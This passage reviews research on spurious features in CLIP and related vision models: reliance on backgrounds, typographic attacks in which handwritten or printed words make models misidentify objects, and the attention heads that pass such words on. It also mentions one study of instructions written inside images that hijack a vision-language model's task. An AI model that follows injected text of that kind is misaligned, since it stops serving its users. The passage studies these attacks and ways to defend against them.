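CLIP now looks more robust. The team attributes this to differences in training data, which lead the two kinds of model to learn different spurious features. The backgrounds in the two sets fit this explanation to some extent. Of the nine animals compared, eight had the same background in the common group of both sets, but seven had different backgrounds in the counter groups. Crocodiles, for instance, were hardest for CLIP on grass and for the ImageNet model near trees. But chance alone would also make a family of models look worse on the set it was used to select, so we can't tell from either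 set which family relies more on backgrounds overall.

CounterAnimal is more useful for comparing CLIP models with each other, and CounterAnimal-I provides a check because no CLIP model selected its photos. Across the five LAION-2B models, the gap on CounterAnimal-I shrinks from 16.5 points for ViT-B/16 to 12.4 for ViT-bigG/14, about half the reduction seen on CounterAnimal. The odds ratios, from the smallest model to the largest, are 2.0, 2.2, 2.1, 2.5 and 2.2, so they don't fall with size.

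The DataComp ViT-L/14 also loses its advantage in odds ratio on these photos (2.4, against 2.2 for LAION-2B), although it is still far more accurate in both groups. Training on more LAION images again helped little. The ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B had a smaller gap than the one trained on LAION-400M (16.5 points against 20.5), but only because it was less accurate in the common group. It was also slightly less accurate in the counter group.

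### How much of the gap comes from the background?

If the background caused the whole gap, removing it should close the gap. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues tested this in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* with HQES, a segmentation model that outlines every object in a picture. They kept one object, replaced everything else with grey, cropped the picture around the object and enlarged it to the original size. The gap for a ViT-L/14 CLIP model fell from 15.0 points to 8.5. They conclude that the background contributes to the gap, but that the photos in the counter group are also harder in themselves.

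A second test used AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that accepts a mask as an extra input channel. The mask marks the region to focus on but leaves the background in the image. The gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence, because AlphaCLIP may still use the background.

The grey-background test has problems too. The researchers kept the object for which CLIP gave the true label the highest probability, so the procedure used the right answer. But the gap was almost the same (8.8 points) when they chose the object without the label, by how confident a group of CLIP models was about it. Cropping is a more serious problem because it also makes the animal larger, so some of the 6.5-point reduction may come from size, not background.

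Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi tried to measure the background's role more directly in *Concept Regions Matter*. Their method of masking regions works as follows:

1. They take CLIP's internal vectors for the patches of an image and group similar patches into clusters, such as a bird, water and rocks.
2. They record the similarity s between the image and the name of the class that CLIP predicted.
3. For each cluster k, they block CLIP's attention to its patches in every layer and record the new similarity s_k. This avoids painting over the image.
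4. They calculate the cluster's weight as its share of the total fall in similarity, w_k = (s − s_k) / Σⱼ(s − s_j).
5. They compare the resulting heatmap with outlines of the object from another segmentation model, and call the prediction foreground-driven or background-driven depending on the overlap.

Suppose the similarity is 0.30 and the image has only two clusters, a bird and water. Blocking the bird lowers the similarity to 0.28, and blocking the water lowers it to 0.22. The bird accounts for 0.02 of the total drop of 0.10, so its weight is 0.2 and the water's is 0.8, which makes the prediction background-driven. If a wrong prediction is foreground-driven, the language model GPT-4o also checks whether the predicted and true classes look alike, as a chimpanzee and a siamang do.

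On CounterAnimal, the method attributed 6.23% of a ViT-B/16 CLIP model's errors in the common group and 7.26% in the counter group to the background. Most errors were confusions between similar animals. The team concludes that accuracy gaps are a poor measure of how much a model relies on backgrounds.

These percentages are shares of errors, not images, since confusions between similar classes make up 60.4% of the total on CounterAnimal and the model gets fewer than half of the images wrong. It misclassified 32.1% of the common group and 46.6% of the counter group, so background-driven errors affect about 2.0% of all images in the common group and 3.4% in the counter group. This 1.4-point difference accounts for only about a tenth of the 14.5-point gap in error rates.

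This is probably an underestimate, because the method examines only what drives wrong predictions. Suppose CLIP recognises a garter snake on grass partly by the grass. On bare earth, without that cue, it relies on the snake and mistakes it for another species. The heatmap then shows a foreground-driven error, although the change of background caused it. *Concept Regions Matter* gives an example of a correct prediction that relied on the background, in which CLIP recognised a water ouzel by the surrounding water.

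The background's true share of the CounterAnimal gap is probably between this estimate and the roughly 40% that disappeared in the grey-background test, although the two studies used different CLIP models. Either way, more than half of the gap seems to come from something else.

### COVAR and the share of errors

*Concept Regions Matter* introduces COVAR, a test that varies the background while keeping the object the same. It uses 50 photos from each of 33 ImageNet classes, including animals, vehicles and furniture. An image-editing model places each object in 20 settings, such as a railway track, a living room and a calm ocean, giving 33,000 images. Each image also has 11 further versions, made for example by shrinking the object within a larger scene, rotating it or showing it from another viewpoint.

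A ViT-B/16 CLIP model was 23.8 points less accurate on the images with new backgrounds than on the original photos. Accuracy hardly changed for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but fell by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels.

Some of this drop may come from the editing, since the team compared the edited images with untouched photos. But the mistakes often matched the new background. CLIP tended to predict trains when the background was a railway track, and one barn spider on a beach was classified as a crab.

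Eighteen models took the test. To see whether backgrounds cause fewer errors in larger models, we can multiply each model's error rate by the share of its errors that are background-driven:

(100% − accuracy) × share of errors = background-driven errors among all images

For the three LAION-2B models with the same patch size, the result hardly changes:

| Model | Accuracy | Share of errors driven by background | Background-driven errors among all images |
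| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-L/14 | 59.7% | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | 60.2% | 16.4% | 6.5% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 61.6% | 17.8% | 6.8% |

The number of parameters grows about sixfold from ViT-L/14 to ViT-bigG/14, but background-driven errors remain equally common. Larger models did somewhat better when the object was shrunk, which leaves more background in the picture. In those images, the rate of background-driven errors fell from 24.8% for ViT-L/14 to 23.3% for ViT-H/14 and 21.7% for ViT-bigG/14.

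This supports the results from the odds ratios, but the problem described above affects it. Heatmaps miss failures caused by the absence of a helpful background. Larger models might have fewer of these failures, and the table wouldn't show it.

### Do smaller patches help?

Patch size seems to have a much larger effect. Among models trained on DataComp-1B, backgrounds caused 23.6% of errors for ViT-B/32 and 14.2% for ViT-B/16. Both scored about 56% on the images with new backgrounds, so general accuracy can't explain the difference. The team concludes that smaller patches consistently reduce reliance on backgrounds.

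The other models in the same results don't fully support "consistently". SigLIP 2 is a 2025 family of vision-language encoders that learned from WebLI, a web data set, with a different loss from CLIP's:

| Training data or family | Patch size | Accuracy | Share of errors driven by background | Background-driven errors among all images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DataComp-1B | 32 | 55.8% | 23.6% | 10.4% |
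| DataComp-1B | 16 | 55.7% | 14.2% | 6.3% |
| OpenAI's data | 32 | 47.9% | 14.0% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI's data | 16 | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% |
| SigLIP 2 | 32 | 54.8% | 36.0% | 16.3% |
| SigLIP 2 | 16 | 64.1% | 19.8% | 7.1% |

Smaller patches made no difference for OpenAI's models on these images. The SigLIP 2 model with small patches did much better than the one with large patches, but it also had a higher resolution (384 pixels rather than 256).

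The measurement may favour small patches. A 32-pixel patch often contains both the edge of the object and some background, so the heatmap is coarser and may overlap more with the background. This can't fully explain the effect, since OpenAI's ViT-B/32 doesn't show it.

When the object was shrunk, smaller patches reduced background-driven errors in all three pairs. The error rate fell from 38.4% to 22.2% for DataComp-1B, from 29.8% to 25.4% for OpenAI's models and from 34.0% to 22.9% for SigLIP 2. This may be because a small object can share a large patch with its surroundings.

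Increasing the resolution further had little effect. Going from 384 to 512 pixels left SigLIP 2's rate on the images with new backgrounds at 7.1%, and going from 224 to 378 pixels reduced the rate only from 6.0% to 5.5% for a ViT-H model trained on DFN-5B.

### Does curated data help?

The team also claims that models trained on curated data such as DataComp-1B rely less on backgrounds, and contrasts them with large models such as ViT-bigG/14. The four ViT-L/14 models at 224 pixels allow a fairer test, because they differ mainly in their training data. The table shows background-driven errors among all images:

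| Training data | New backgrounds | New backgrounds and smaller objects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 7.4% | 21.6% |
| LAION-2B | 6.8% | 24.8% |
| DFN-2B | 6.4% | 20.4% |
| DataComp-1B | 5.9% | 20.4% |

The two stricter sets do best, but they beat LAION-2B by less than one point on objects of ordinary size and by about four points on small ones. With only 33 classes, a difference of less than a point could easily come from the choice of classes.

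The advantage also disappears for large patches, where the DataComp ViT-B/32 makes more background-driven errors than OpenAI's (10.4% against 7.3%), although it is more accurate overall. The share that the team calls substantial for large models, about 30 to 33% of errors on shrunken objects, is close to the DataComp ViT-L/14's 30.2%.

Better data therefore appears to reduce reliance on backgrounds slightly, and it raises accuracy on CounterAnimal by much more. Neither test shows which part of the filtering is responsible. The filters mostly select for overall quality, so they may not change how often a particular animal appears on a particular background.

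Newer models don't necessarily rely less on backgrounds. The largest SigLIP 2 model in the comparison was more accurate on new backgrounds than the LAION-2B ViT-bigG/14 (63.3% against 61.6%), but a larger share of its errors were background-driven (25.3% against 17.8%). It made these errors on 9.3% of all images, compared with 6.8% for the LAION-2B model.

### Waterbirds

Waterbirds doesn't have CounterAnimal's selection problem, because its creators didn't choose photos based on a model's mistakes. Rubinstein and colleagues compared two of OpenAI's CLIP models on it. In their worst groups, the ResNet-50 scored 72.9% and the larger ViT-L/14 scored 83.6%.

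Replacing the background with grey, using the true label to pick out the bird, raised worst-group accuracy to 92.5% for the ResNet-50 and 96.0% for ViT-L/14. The larger model gained less from masking, so in absolute terms the background hurt it less. But masking removed a similar share of both models' worst-group errors (72% for the ResNet-50 and 76% for ViT-L/14). The pattern was similar on COVAR, where larger models made fewer errors but the share due to backgrounds barely changed. Cropping may again have contributed to the gains.

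More images don't guarantee better results on Waterbirds either. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* reports that OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, is more sensitive to the background than CLIPpy, trained on 12 million. CLIPpy is a version of CLIP modified to represent the separate objects in a scene, so the comparison shows that changes to the model can outweigh a large difference in data. It doesn't show that CLIP would do better with fewer images.

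*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) used Waterbirds to test whether removing certain internal features would remove a spurious correlation with the background. It dropped the test because its three models, SigLIP, an ordinary vision transformer and DINOv2 (which learns from images without captions), didn't seem to pick up the correlation.

They offer no explanation. These models may represent birds clearly enough that a classifier trained on the biased images gains little from using the background. But SigLIP models do make background-driven errors on COVAR, which has more varied classes and requires choosing among 1,000 names instead of two. A model that ignores water when separating waterbirds from landbirds may still use it when deciding whether a small brown bird is a water ouzel.

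## Do larger models rely more on text written in images?

Larger CLIP models are usually better at reading text in images, but they aren't consistently more likely to misclassify an object as whatever is named by a word written next to it. Patch size and the choice of training images have clearer effects. When an image encoder feeds a language model, larger language models are mostly less affected by misleading words.

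### Reading a word and being misled by it

According to Goh, Olah and colleagues' *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read. OpenAI's summary of that work, *Multimodal neurons*, describes a neuron that responds to a picture of a spider, an image of the word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Another neuron responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and the team could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by activating this neuron. Photographs of handwritten words often fooled the model too, and the team called these typographic attacks.

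A model should sometimes rely on text in an image, since the title on a book's cover is the best evidence of which book it is. A written word becomes a spurious feature when it changes the answer to a question about something else, as when a note with the word "taxi" makes a model label a clock as a taxi. Typographic sensitivity is the degree to which words written in an image change a model's answer about what the image shows. A model that can't read has no typographic sensitivity, but a model that reads perfectly could also have none if it represents the object and the word separately and uses the right one.

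CLIP seems to represent both the object in an image and the text written on it. In *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) gave CLIP a picture of a cat with the word "dog" printed on it. CLIP chose wrongly when the only options were "an image of a dog" and "an image of a cat", but it could tell the animal from the word when the options also included descriptions such as "a cat with the word 'dog' written on it". So some of the errors in zero-shot classification come from making the model choose between two things that are both in the picture.

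### Sticky notes and 99 encoders

The broadest test of typographic sensitivity comes from Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*. Nine people photographed everyday objects with their phones, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The set has 1,162 photographs, 660 kinds of object and 206 words, and each photograph has two edited twins:

- In NoSCAM, the team painted over the word in the colour of the note.
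- In SynthSCAM, they printed the same word back onto the note digitally.

The scene is otherwise the same in all three versions, so a difference in accuracy must come from the word. CounterAnimal lacks this control because its common and uncommon backgrounds come from different photographs.

The team compared the encoder's vector for each image with the vectors for the object's name and the written word, and counted the closer of the two as the prediction. Guessing would score 50%, and a score below 50% means the model predicted the written word more often than the object. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 99.1% on the photographs without words and 40.1% on those with handwritten words.

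Across 99 encoders, handwritten words lowered accuracy by 26 points on average and printed words by 36, perhaps because print is easier to read. Accuracy also fell as the sticky note took up more of the picture. Handwritten and printed words mostly caused errors on the same photographs. For encoders that scored above 90% without words, both led to the same outcome in about 85% of cases.

Not all encoders lost accuracy when the images contained words. The list includes 13 ViT-B/32 models that, judging by their names, were trained on only 13 million or 128 million samples. With or without the words, the models trained on 13 million samples scored between 73% and 77%, and those trained on 128 million scored between 88% and 91%. These models apparently can hardly read, so the words can't mislead them. If they were excluded, the average drop in accuracy would be about 30 points.

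Westerhoff and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between parameter count and accuracy on SCAM across 99 encoders. But the encoders differ in training data, patch size and training length, which could hide an effect of size.

### Parameters or patch size?

Six of the encoders learned from the same data set, LAION-2B. The table shows their accuracy on SCAM, on its printed version and on RTA-100, an older set of 1,000 photographs with handwritten notes:

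| Model | SCAM | SynthSCAM | RTA-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/32 | 74.7% | 56.2% | 66.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 69.2% | 52.3% | 64.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | 62.5% | 48.2% | 56.4% |
| ViT-H/14 | 63.0% | 47.6% | 55.6% |
| ViT-g/14 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 50.1% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 70.9% | 58.9% | 58.5% |

Most of the drop in accuracy on SCAM happens in the first three rows, where the patches get smaller as the models get larger. Between ViT-L/14 and ViT-g/14, the patch size stays the same and accuracy hardly changes. ViT-bigG/14, the largest model, does better than all the others with 14-pixel patches, and without it the results would suggest that larger models are simply easier to mislead.

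Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that smaller patches generally make models more susceptible. The best comparison is between ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, which have about the same number of parameters. Their full results include this pair for six training sets:

| Training data | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 60.8% | 39.7% | 40.1% |
| LAION-400M (average of two checkpoints) | 63.5% | 69.0% | 67.0% |
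| LAION-2B | 74.7% | 69.2% | 62.5% |
| DataComp XL | 79.3% | 68.4% | 60.4% |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 77.0% | 58.7% | 57.7% |
| MetaCLIP, full set | 79.9% | 60.8% | 63.1% |

Halving the patch size lowered accuracy on SCAM by 5 to 21 points for five of the six training sets, all except LAION-400M. Moving on to ViT-L/14, which has many more parameters and slightly smaller patches, changed accuracy by between −8 and +2 points. Patch size therefore seems to matter more than the number of parameters.

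The likely reason is that small patches make writing easier to read. A word 48 pixels wide covers only two or three 32-pixel patches, from which the network has to recover all its letters. With 16-pixel patches, the same word covers three or four. So small patches probably increase typographic sensitivity, even though they seemed to reduce background errors for small objects.

Higher resolution should help with reading in the same way, but its effect is less consistent. Raising the resolution of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 from 224 to 336 pixels lowered its accuracy on SCAM from 40.1% to 33.9%. For SigLIP models with 16-pixel patches, going from 224 to 512 pixels raised accuracy from 81.4% to 85.7%.

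ViT-bigG/14 may do better because it is larger. It also beats ViT-L/14 among the models trained on MetaCLIP's full set (68.0% against 63.1%). But in a third family, trained on DataComp-1B with a different recipe called CLIPA, the smallest of the three models does best, with ViT-L/14 at 72.6%, ViT-H/14 at 64.7% and ViT-bigG/14 at 68.0%.

Different training runs of the same architecture can also differ by this much. SCAM includes two ViT-g/14 models trained on LAION-2B. One scores 69.3% and the other 61.9%, and judging by their names, the first saw 12 billion samples and the second 34 billion. A ViT-H/14 trained on LAION-2B with the CLIPA recipe at 336 pixels scores 71.9%, compared with 63.0% for the ordinary one. Shorter training can't explain the result for ViT-bigG/14, which saw about 39 billion samples. But with one model per size, a gap of eight points isn't strong evidence of an effect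 of size.

### One architecture, ten sets of images

The choice of training images has a larger effect than size. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ViT-B/16 models trained by the OpenCLIP team on ten data sets. CommonPool is a large collection of unfiltered web pairs from the makers of DataComp, and several of the sets are filtered versions of it. The training lengths come from the models' names:

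| Training data | Samples seen | Accuracy on SCAM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CommonPool, captions that match ImageNet classes | 1 billion | 91.8% |
| CommonPool, images that match ImageNet classes | 1 billion | 91.0% |
| CommonPool, basic filter | 1 billion | 90.1% |
| CommonPool, unfiltered | 1 billion | 88.7% |
| DataComp L | 1 billion | 80.1% |
| CommonPool, LAION's filter | 1 billion | 79.2% |
| CommonPool, filtered by CLIP score | 1 billion | 71.2% |
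| LAION-2B | 34 billion | 69.2% |
| LAION-400M | about 13 billion | 69.0% |
| DataComp XL | 13 billion | 68.4% |

Accuracy ranges from 68.4% to 91.8% among models with the same architecture. Training length probably explains part of this range, since the three least accurate models saw at least ten times as many samples as the others. The seven models trained on 1 billion samples allow a better comparison, and their accuracy still varies by more than 20 points.

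Training on more images from the same source had no consistent effect. Using LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M left accuracy almost unchanged for ViT-B/16, raised it by 11 points for ViT-B/32, and lowered it by about 4 points for ViT-L/14.

The most informative comparison is between models trained on unfiltered CommonPool and those trained on the version filtered by CLIP score, which keeps the images that best match their captions, as scored by OpenAI's ViT-L/14. Filtering lowered SCAM accuracy from 88.7% to 71.2%. It also lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 57.6% for ViT-L/14 models trained on a larger pool for 13 billion samples.

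Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that the filtering model passes its weakness on to models trained on the data it selects, presumably because it prefers images containing words from their captions. LAION's filter also relies on an OpenAI CLIP model. It lowered accuracy for ViT-B/16 but not for ViT-L/14, which scored 74.9% when trained on the filtered set.

However, filtering also improves models in general, and a better model is likely to read text better. A ViT-B/16 trained on unfiltered CommonPool may resist misleading words partly because it hasn't learned to read well. SCAM's two-way choice is too easy to show differences in general quality, since all ten models score above 97% on the photographs without words.

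### Why web captions reward reading

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, looked for the cause in the data by running text-recognition software on nearly 2 billion images in LAION-2B and comparing the words it found with the captions. About 55% of the images contain text. In 61% of those, the caption repeats at least one of the words, making it what the team calls a parrot caption. Across the whole set, 15% of caption words also appear in the image, or about 30% allowing for small spelling differences.

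If an image is a concert poster and its caption names the band, a model that reads the name can identify the caption almost with certainty, while one that only recognises a poster can narrow the choice to the captions of all the posters in the batch.

To test how much text affects the filtering, the team erased it from the images and filled in the gaps. They then measured the similarity between each image and its caption with OpenAI's ViT-B/32:

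| Images | Average similarity to the caption |
| --- | --- |
| Images without text | 0.322 |
| Images with text | 0.336 |
| The same images with the text erased | 0.297 |
| The same images with other areas erased | 0.326 |

LAION discarded image-caption pairs with a similarity below 0.28. If an image scores 0.30 with the text written in it and 0.27 with that text removed, the filter keeps the pair only because of the text.

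CC-12M's image-caption pairs were selected with rules instead of a CLIP model, but its captions also repeat text from the images. Only 37% of its images contain text. Among images with text, 16% of caption words appear in the image, compared with 28% in LAION-2B. Training on web captions therefore encourages models to read text in images to some extent even without CLIP filtering, and the filtering probably adds to this. The comparison isn't conclusive because the two datasets differ in other ways.

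Lin and colleagues then trained CLIP models on subsets of LAION-2B with 3 million pairs each. This is the ImageNet accuracy of the ResNet-50 models:

| Training pairs | ImageNet accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Random sample | 20.4% |
| Images without text | 22.8% |
| Images with text | 7.1% |
| Images with text that the caption doesn't repeat | 19.3% |
| Images with text, and at least 30% of caption words repeat it | 3.1% |
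| Images with text, and all caption words repeat it | 1.2% |

Text in the images did little harm unless the captions repeated it. In that case, the models learned to match words but learned very little about objects. This fits the idea that reading is a shortcut, since training teaches a model less about what things look like if it can solve the task by reading. Another possible explanation is that captions that only repeat printed words contain little information about objects.

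The team also trained a model from scratch on 107 million LAION pairs whose images had no detected text. To measure reading, they rendered single words on blank backgrounds and calculated the similarity between each picture and its word. The average similarity was 0.163 for the new model, 0.317 for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and 0.368 for a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B. The new model's ImageNet accuracy was lower (52.6%, against 63.3% and 66.6%), but it also had far fewer training images. Westerhoff and colleagues didn't include this model in their test.

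Lin and colleagues conclude that the LAION-2B model is more biased towards text than OpenAI's. On SCAM, however, the LAION-2B model is harder to mislead (74.7% against 60.8%). If both measurements are right, the model that responds more strongly to printed words is less likely to misidentify an object because of them. But similarity scores from different models aren't necessarily on the same scale. Cherti and colleagues also tested reading, using house numbers, and found that OpenAI's data gave better results than LAION's.

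Removing all images with text could also make a model worse at reading. The team trained versions of BLIP, another vision-language model, on 3 million pairs. The version trained only on images with text did better than one trained on a random sample on TextVQA, a test that requires reading (19.1% against 15.4%), but worse on questions about ordinary photographs (68.9% against 71.1%). Developers who want a model to read signs and documents therefore have to decide how many images with text to include.

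### Reading without captions

CLIP learns to read from captions that repeat the words printed in images, but a model can also learn to represent text without captions. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning (2025)* trained models on web images alone and tested them on questions about pictures. These caption-free models improved as they grew, while CLIP models showed no clear improvement with size. The caption-free models did particularly well on questions about text and charts when their training images contained more text.

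So the amount of text in the images matters even without captions that make reading it useful. This may be because a model has to represent the letters in an image to predict its hidden parts or to match two views of it.

These tests measure reading, not typographic sensitivity, because the text in the images is relevant to the questions. A caption-free model that represents printed words well may still not associate them with the objects they name, since nothing in its training places a picture of the word "dog" close to a picture of a dog. CLIP's training places the two pictures close together whenever both captions mention dogs. The truck experiment by Kauffmann and colleagues is consistent with this, since inserted logos lowered CLIP's accuracy but barely affected the two caption-free models.

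### The attention heads that pass on the word

*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff et al., 2025) examines five OpenCLIP vision transformers, from ViT-B to ViT-bigG, to find the parts that let text written in an image affect the final answer. In these models, attention heads move information between image patches and into the cls token, a summary vector that becomes the model's representation of the image.

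The team printed wrong class names on pictures from 100 ImageNet classes. They then trained two simple classifiers on the summary vector from each layer, one to recognise the object and the other to recognise the printed word. Information about the object built up gradually through the network, while information about the word was almost absent from the early layers and rose sharply in the second half. By the last layer, the word classifier was more than 99% accurate for all model sizes.

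To find the heads responsible, they added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and calculated how much of each head's attention goes to that area:

score = attention to patches with text / attention to all patches

For example, if a head gives 0.30 of its attention to patches with text, 0.10 to other patches and the rest to the summary vector, its score for that image is 0.75. The team added up each head's scores over all images and ranked the heads by their totals. Starting with the highest-ranked head, they switched heads off one at a time by removing each head's contribution to the summary vector. They kept a head switched off if this raised accuracy on pictures with misleading words, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures had fallen by one point.

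Only a few heads were needed at any size. The table also shows how well each original model reads, measured by whether it picks the right word for a picture from a short list:

| Model | Reading | Ordinary pictures | With a wrong word | Loss | Heads switched off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B | 55.5% | 74.4% | 46.9% | 27.4 points | 8 |
| ViT-L | 65.8% | 79.8% | 51.9% | 27.9 points | 29 |
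| ViT-H | 63.5% | 83.7% | 54.1% | 29.7 points | 24 |
| ViT-g | 65.1% | 83.2% | 46.7% | 36.5 points | 29 |
| ViT-bigG | 74.8% | 85.1% | 61.9% | 23.2 points | 26 |

ViT-bigG, the largest model, reads text best by a wide margin, yet it loses the least accuracy when the written word is wrong. ViT-g reads about as well as ViT-L but loses nearly 9 points more. So reading ability doesn't determine how much misleading text lowers a model's accuracy, at least once the model can read reasonably well. SCAM also reports a good result for ViT-bigG, but both studies probably used the same published model, so their agreement isn't independent evidence about size.

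The number of heads doesn't grow steadily either. It rises from 8 in ViT-B to 29 in ViT-L and then stays between 24 and 29. By the team's count, these heads make up 10.1% of the total in ViT-L and 4.5% in ViT-bigG. Words seem to reach the summary vector through only a small share of the heads, even as models grow.

Switching off the heads raised accuracy on pictures with misleading words by 17 to 22 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by less than one point. As intended, it also made the models worse at reading. ViT-B's score on the reading test fell from 55.5% to 25.0%, while ViT-bigG's fell only from 74.8% to 54.5%. Larger models may have other ways of reading that were left in place, but the procedure could also have stopped too early to find them all.

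A simpler method, finding the words with text-recognition software and blurring them, raised ViT-bigG's accuracy on pictures with misleading words from 61.9% to 80.8%, compared with 78.6% after switching off the heads. Blurred words still cover parts of the object, yet accuracy came close to the 85.1% on ordinary pictures, so most of the loss must come from the meaning of the words.

Misleading text in images can also affect specialised models. Printing misleading labels on skin images reduced the accuracy of a melanoma detector built on OpenCLIP's ViT-L from 84.1% to 62.1% on one test, and switching off the heads restored it to 81.4%.

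### Larger language models mostly resist better

A large vision-language model is a language model that receives images through a vision encoder and answers in text. Westerhoff and colleagues showed eleven of them SCAM's photographs and asked what the image depicts, with the object and the written word as the two options:

| Model | Without the word | With the handwritten word |
| --- | --- | --- |
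| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

(A twelfth, LLaVA with an 8B version of Llama 3, scored 39.5% with the word.) The numbers followed by B are billions of parameters.

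The largest LLaVA and Gemma models resist misleading words in images much better than the smaller ones. But accuracy doesn't rise steadily with size. It stays flat or falls between the two smaller sizes in both families, and Llama 3.2 Vision does worse than LLaVA 34B despite having far more parameters. The LLaVA models also differ in more than size, because the 34B version uses the language model Yi and the 13B version uses Vicuna. The strongest models in the test date from 2024 and 2025, so these results are weak evidence about their successors.

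The LLaVA results are still informative because all the versions use the same image encoder, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels. On its own, this encoder chose the object in only 33.9% of SCAM's photographs, but LLaVA with the 34B language model chose it in 84.9%. The encoder's output must therefore have contained information about the object, as Cheng and colleagues' experiments with more detailed options suggested. LLaVA also receives vectors for the individual patches, not only the summary vector, so the word may be less likely to displace the object.

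LLaVA also reads better with a larger language model. Its accuracy on TextVQA is 63.8% with Vicuna 7B, 66.9% with Vicuna 13B and 69.3% with Yi 34B. Again, the models that read better are not misled more. Westerhoff and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Kimura and colleagues that found the opposite relationship. That study tested whether instructions written in an image could hijack a model's task, and a model can follow such instructions only if it can read them.

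Westerhoff and colleagues suspect that large vision-language models inherit their image encoders' weakness to text in images, but their experiment doesn't support this. They trained a version of LLaVA 1.5 7B with a ViT-L/14 from the CLIPA family. The encoder scores 74.8% on SCAM by itself, but the new model scored 45.5%, lower than the original LLaVA's 54.7%. The new model was also worse on photographs without words (89.7% against 97.2%), so it may have been a weaker model overall. The team tried only two encoders with one small language model and didn't tune the training settings.

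Some prompts reduce the problem, but adding the sentence "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks." left accuracy largely unchanged. Cheng and colleagues had more success asking for a fuller description of the image before the answer. In their own tests of LLaVA and a similar model, InstructBLIP, this reduced the average accuracy drop caused by misleading text from 42.1 to 13.9 points. Describing the image probably adds the object to the text that the language model uses to answer.

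## Does scale reduce many spurious features at once?

On tests that cover dozens of spurious features, models pretrained on larger or more finely labelled image sets do better on average than models trained on ImageNet alone. Larger CLIP models also do better than smaller ones. But performance on some features hardly improves, and part of the gain disappears when developers fine-tune a model on ImageNet.

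### Searching ImageNet for harmful features

Tests for backgrounds and written words start from a cue that researchers already suspect. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, instead searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for cues. They call a spurious feature harmful if it triggers the class on its own, as when a classifier labels an empty bird feeder "hummingbird". A harmful feature can also make classifiers mislabel images of another class. Water jets appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so classifiers label many fountains "fireboat".

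The search had four steps:

1. They took a ResNet-50 trained against adversarial perturbations, because the internal features of such networks are easier to visualise.
2. For each class, they applied principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which data vary, to the network's final features. One component for hummingbirds corresponded to pictures with a feeder.
3. They started from a plain grey image and changed it to increase a component's contribution to the class score. If the result showed a feeder and no bird, and the network still confidently answered "hummingbird", the feature was probably harmful.
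4. One person inspected ten components per class, which took about 13 hours in total, and a second person checked the choices.

This left 322 features in 233 classes. The team chose 100 of these features, collected 75 photographs showing each one without the object, and called the set Spurious ImageNet.

A model's spurious AUC for a class is the probability that it gives a higher score for that class to a random test photo of the class than to a random photo showing only the spurious feature. A perfect model gets 1, and a model that can't tell the two kinds of photo apart gets 0.5. With 50 hummingbird photos and 75 photos of feeders without hummingbirds, there are 3,750 pairs, so a model that ranks 3,000 of them correctly has an AUC of 0.8. The final score is the mean AUC over the 100 classes.

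### Pretraining helps, but tuning undoes part of the gain

ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with many more classes. Three architectures show the effect of learning from it:

| Architecture | ImageNet only | ImageNet-21k, then tuned on ImageNet | ImageNet-21k only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |

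These models lost between a sixth and almost half of their gains after tuning on ImageNet. Neuhaus and colleagues think the gain depends on whether the pretraining set has a separate class for the spurious feature. ImageNet-21k has classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, so a model trained on it can label a flag as a flag instead of a flagpole. After tuning, "flag" is no longer a possible label, which may explain some of the loss.

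Models pretrained on much larger web datasets scored no higher. A CLIP ViT-L pretrained on LAION-2B and fine-tuned on ImageNet scored 0.912, and a ViT-L pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned the same way scored 0.914. A ResNet-50 pretrained on a billion Instagram images scored 0.850, and one trained only on ImageNet scored 0.851, though the two training recipes differed.

Adding parameters had no consistent effect either. Among four EfficientNets trained with 300 million additional images, the smallest scored highest (0.924) and the largest scored 0.914. For ConvNeXt models trained on ImageNet-21k, the score rose only from 0.939 for the base version to 0.945 for the extra-large version.

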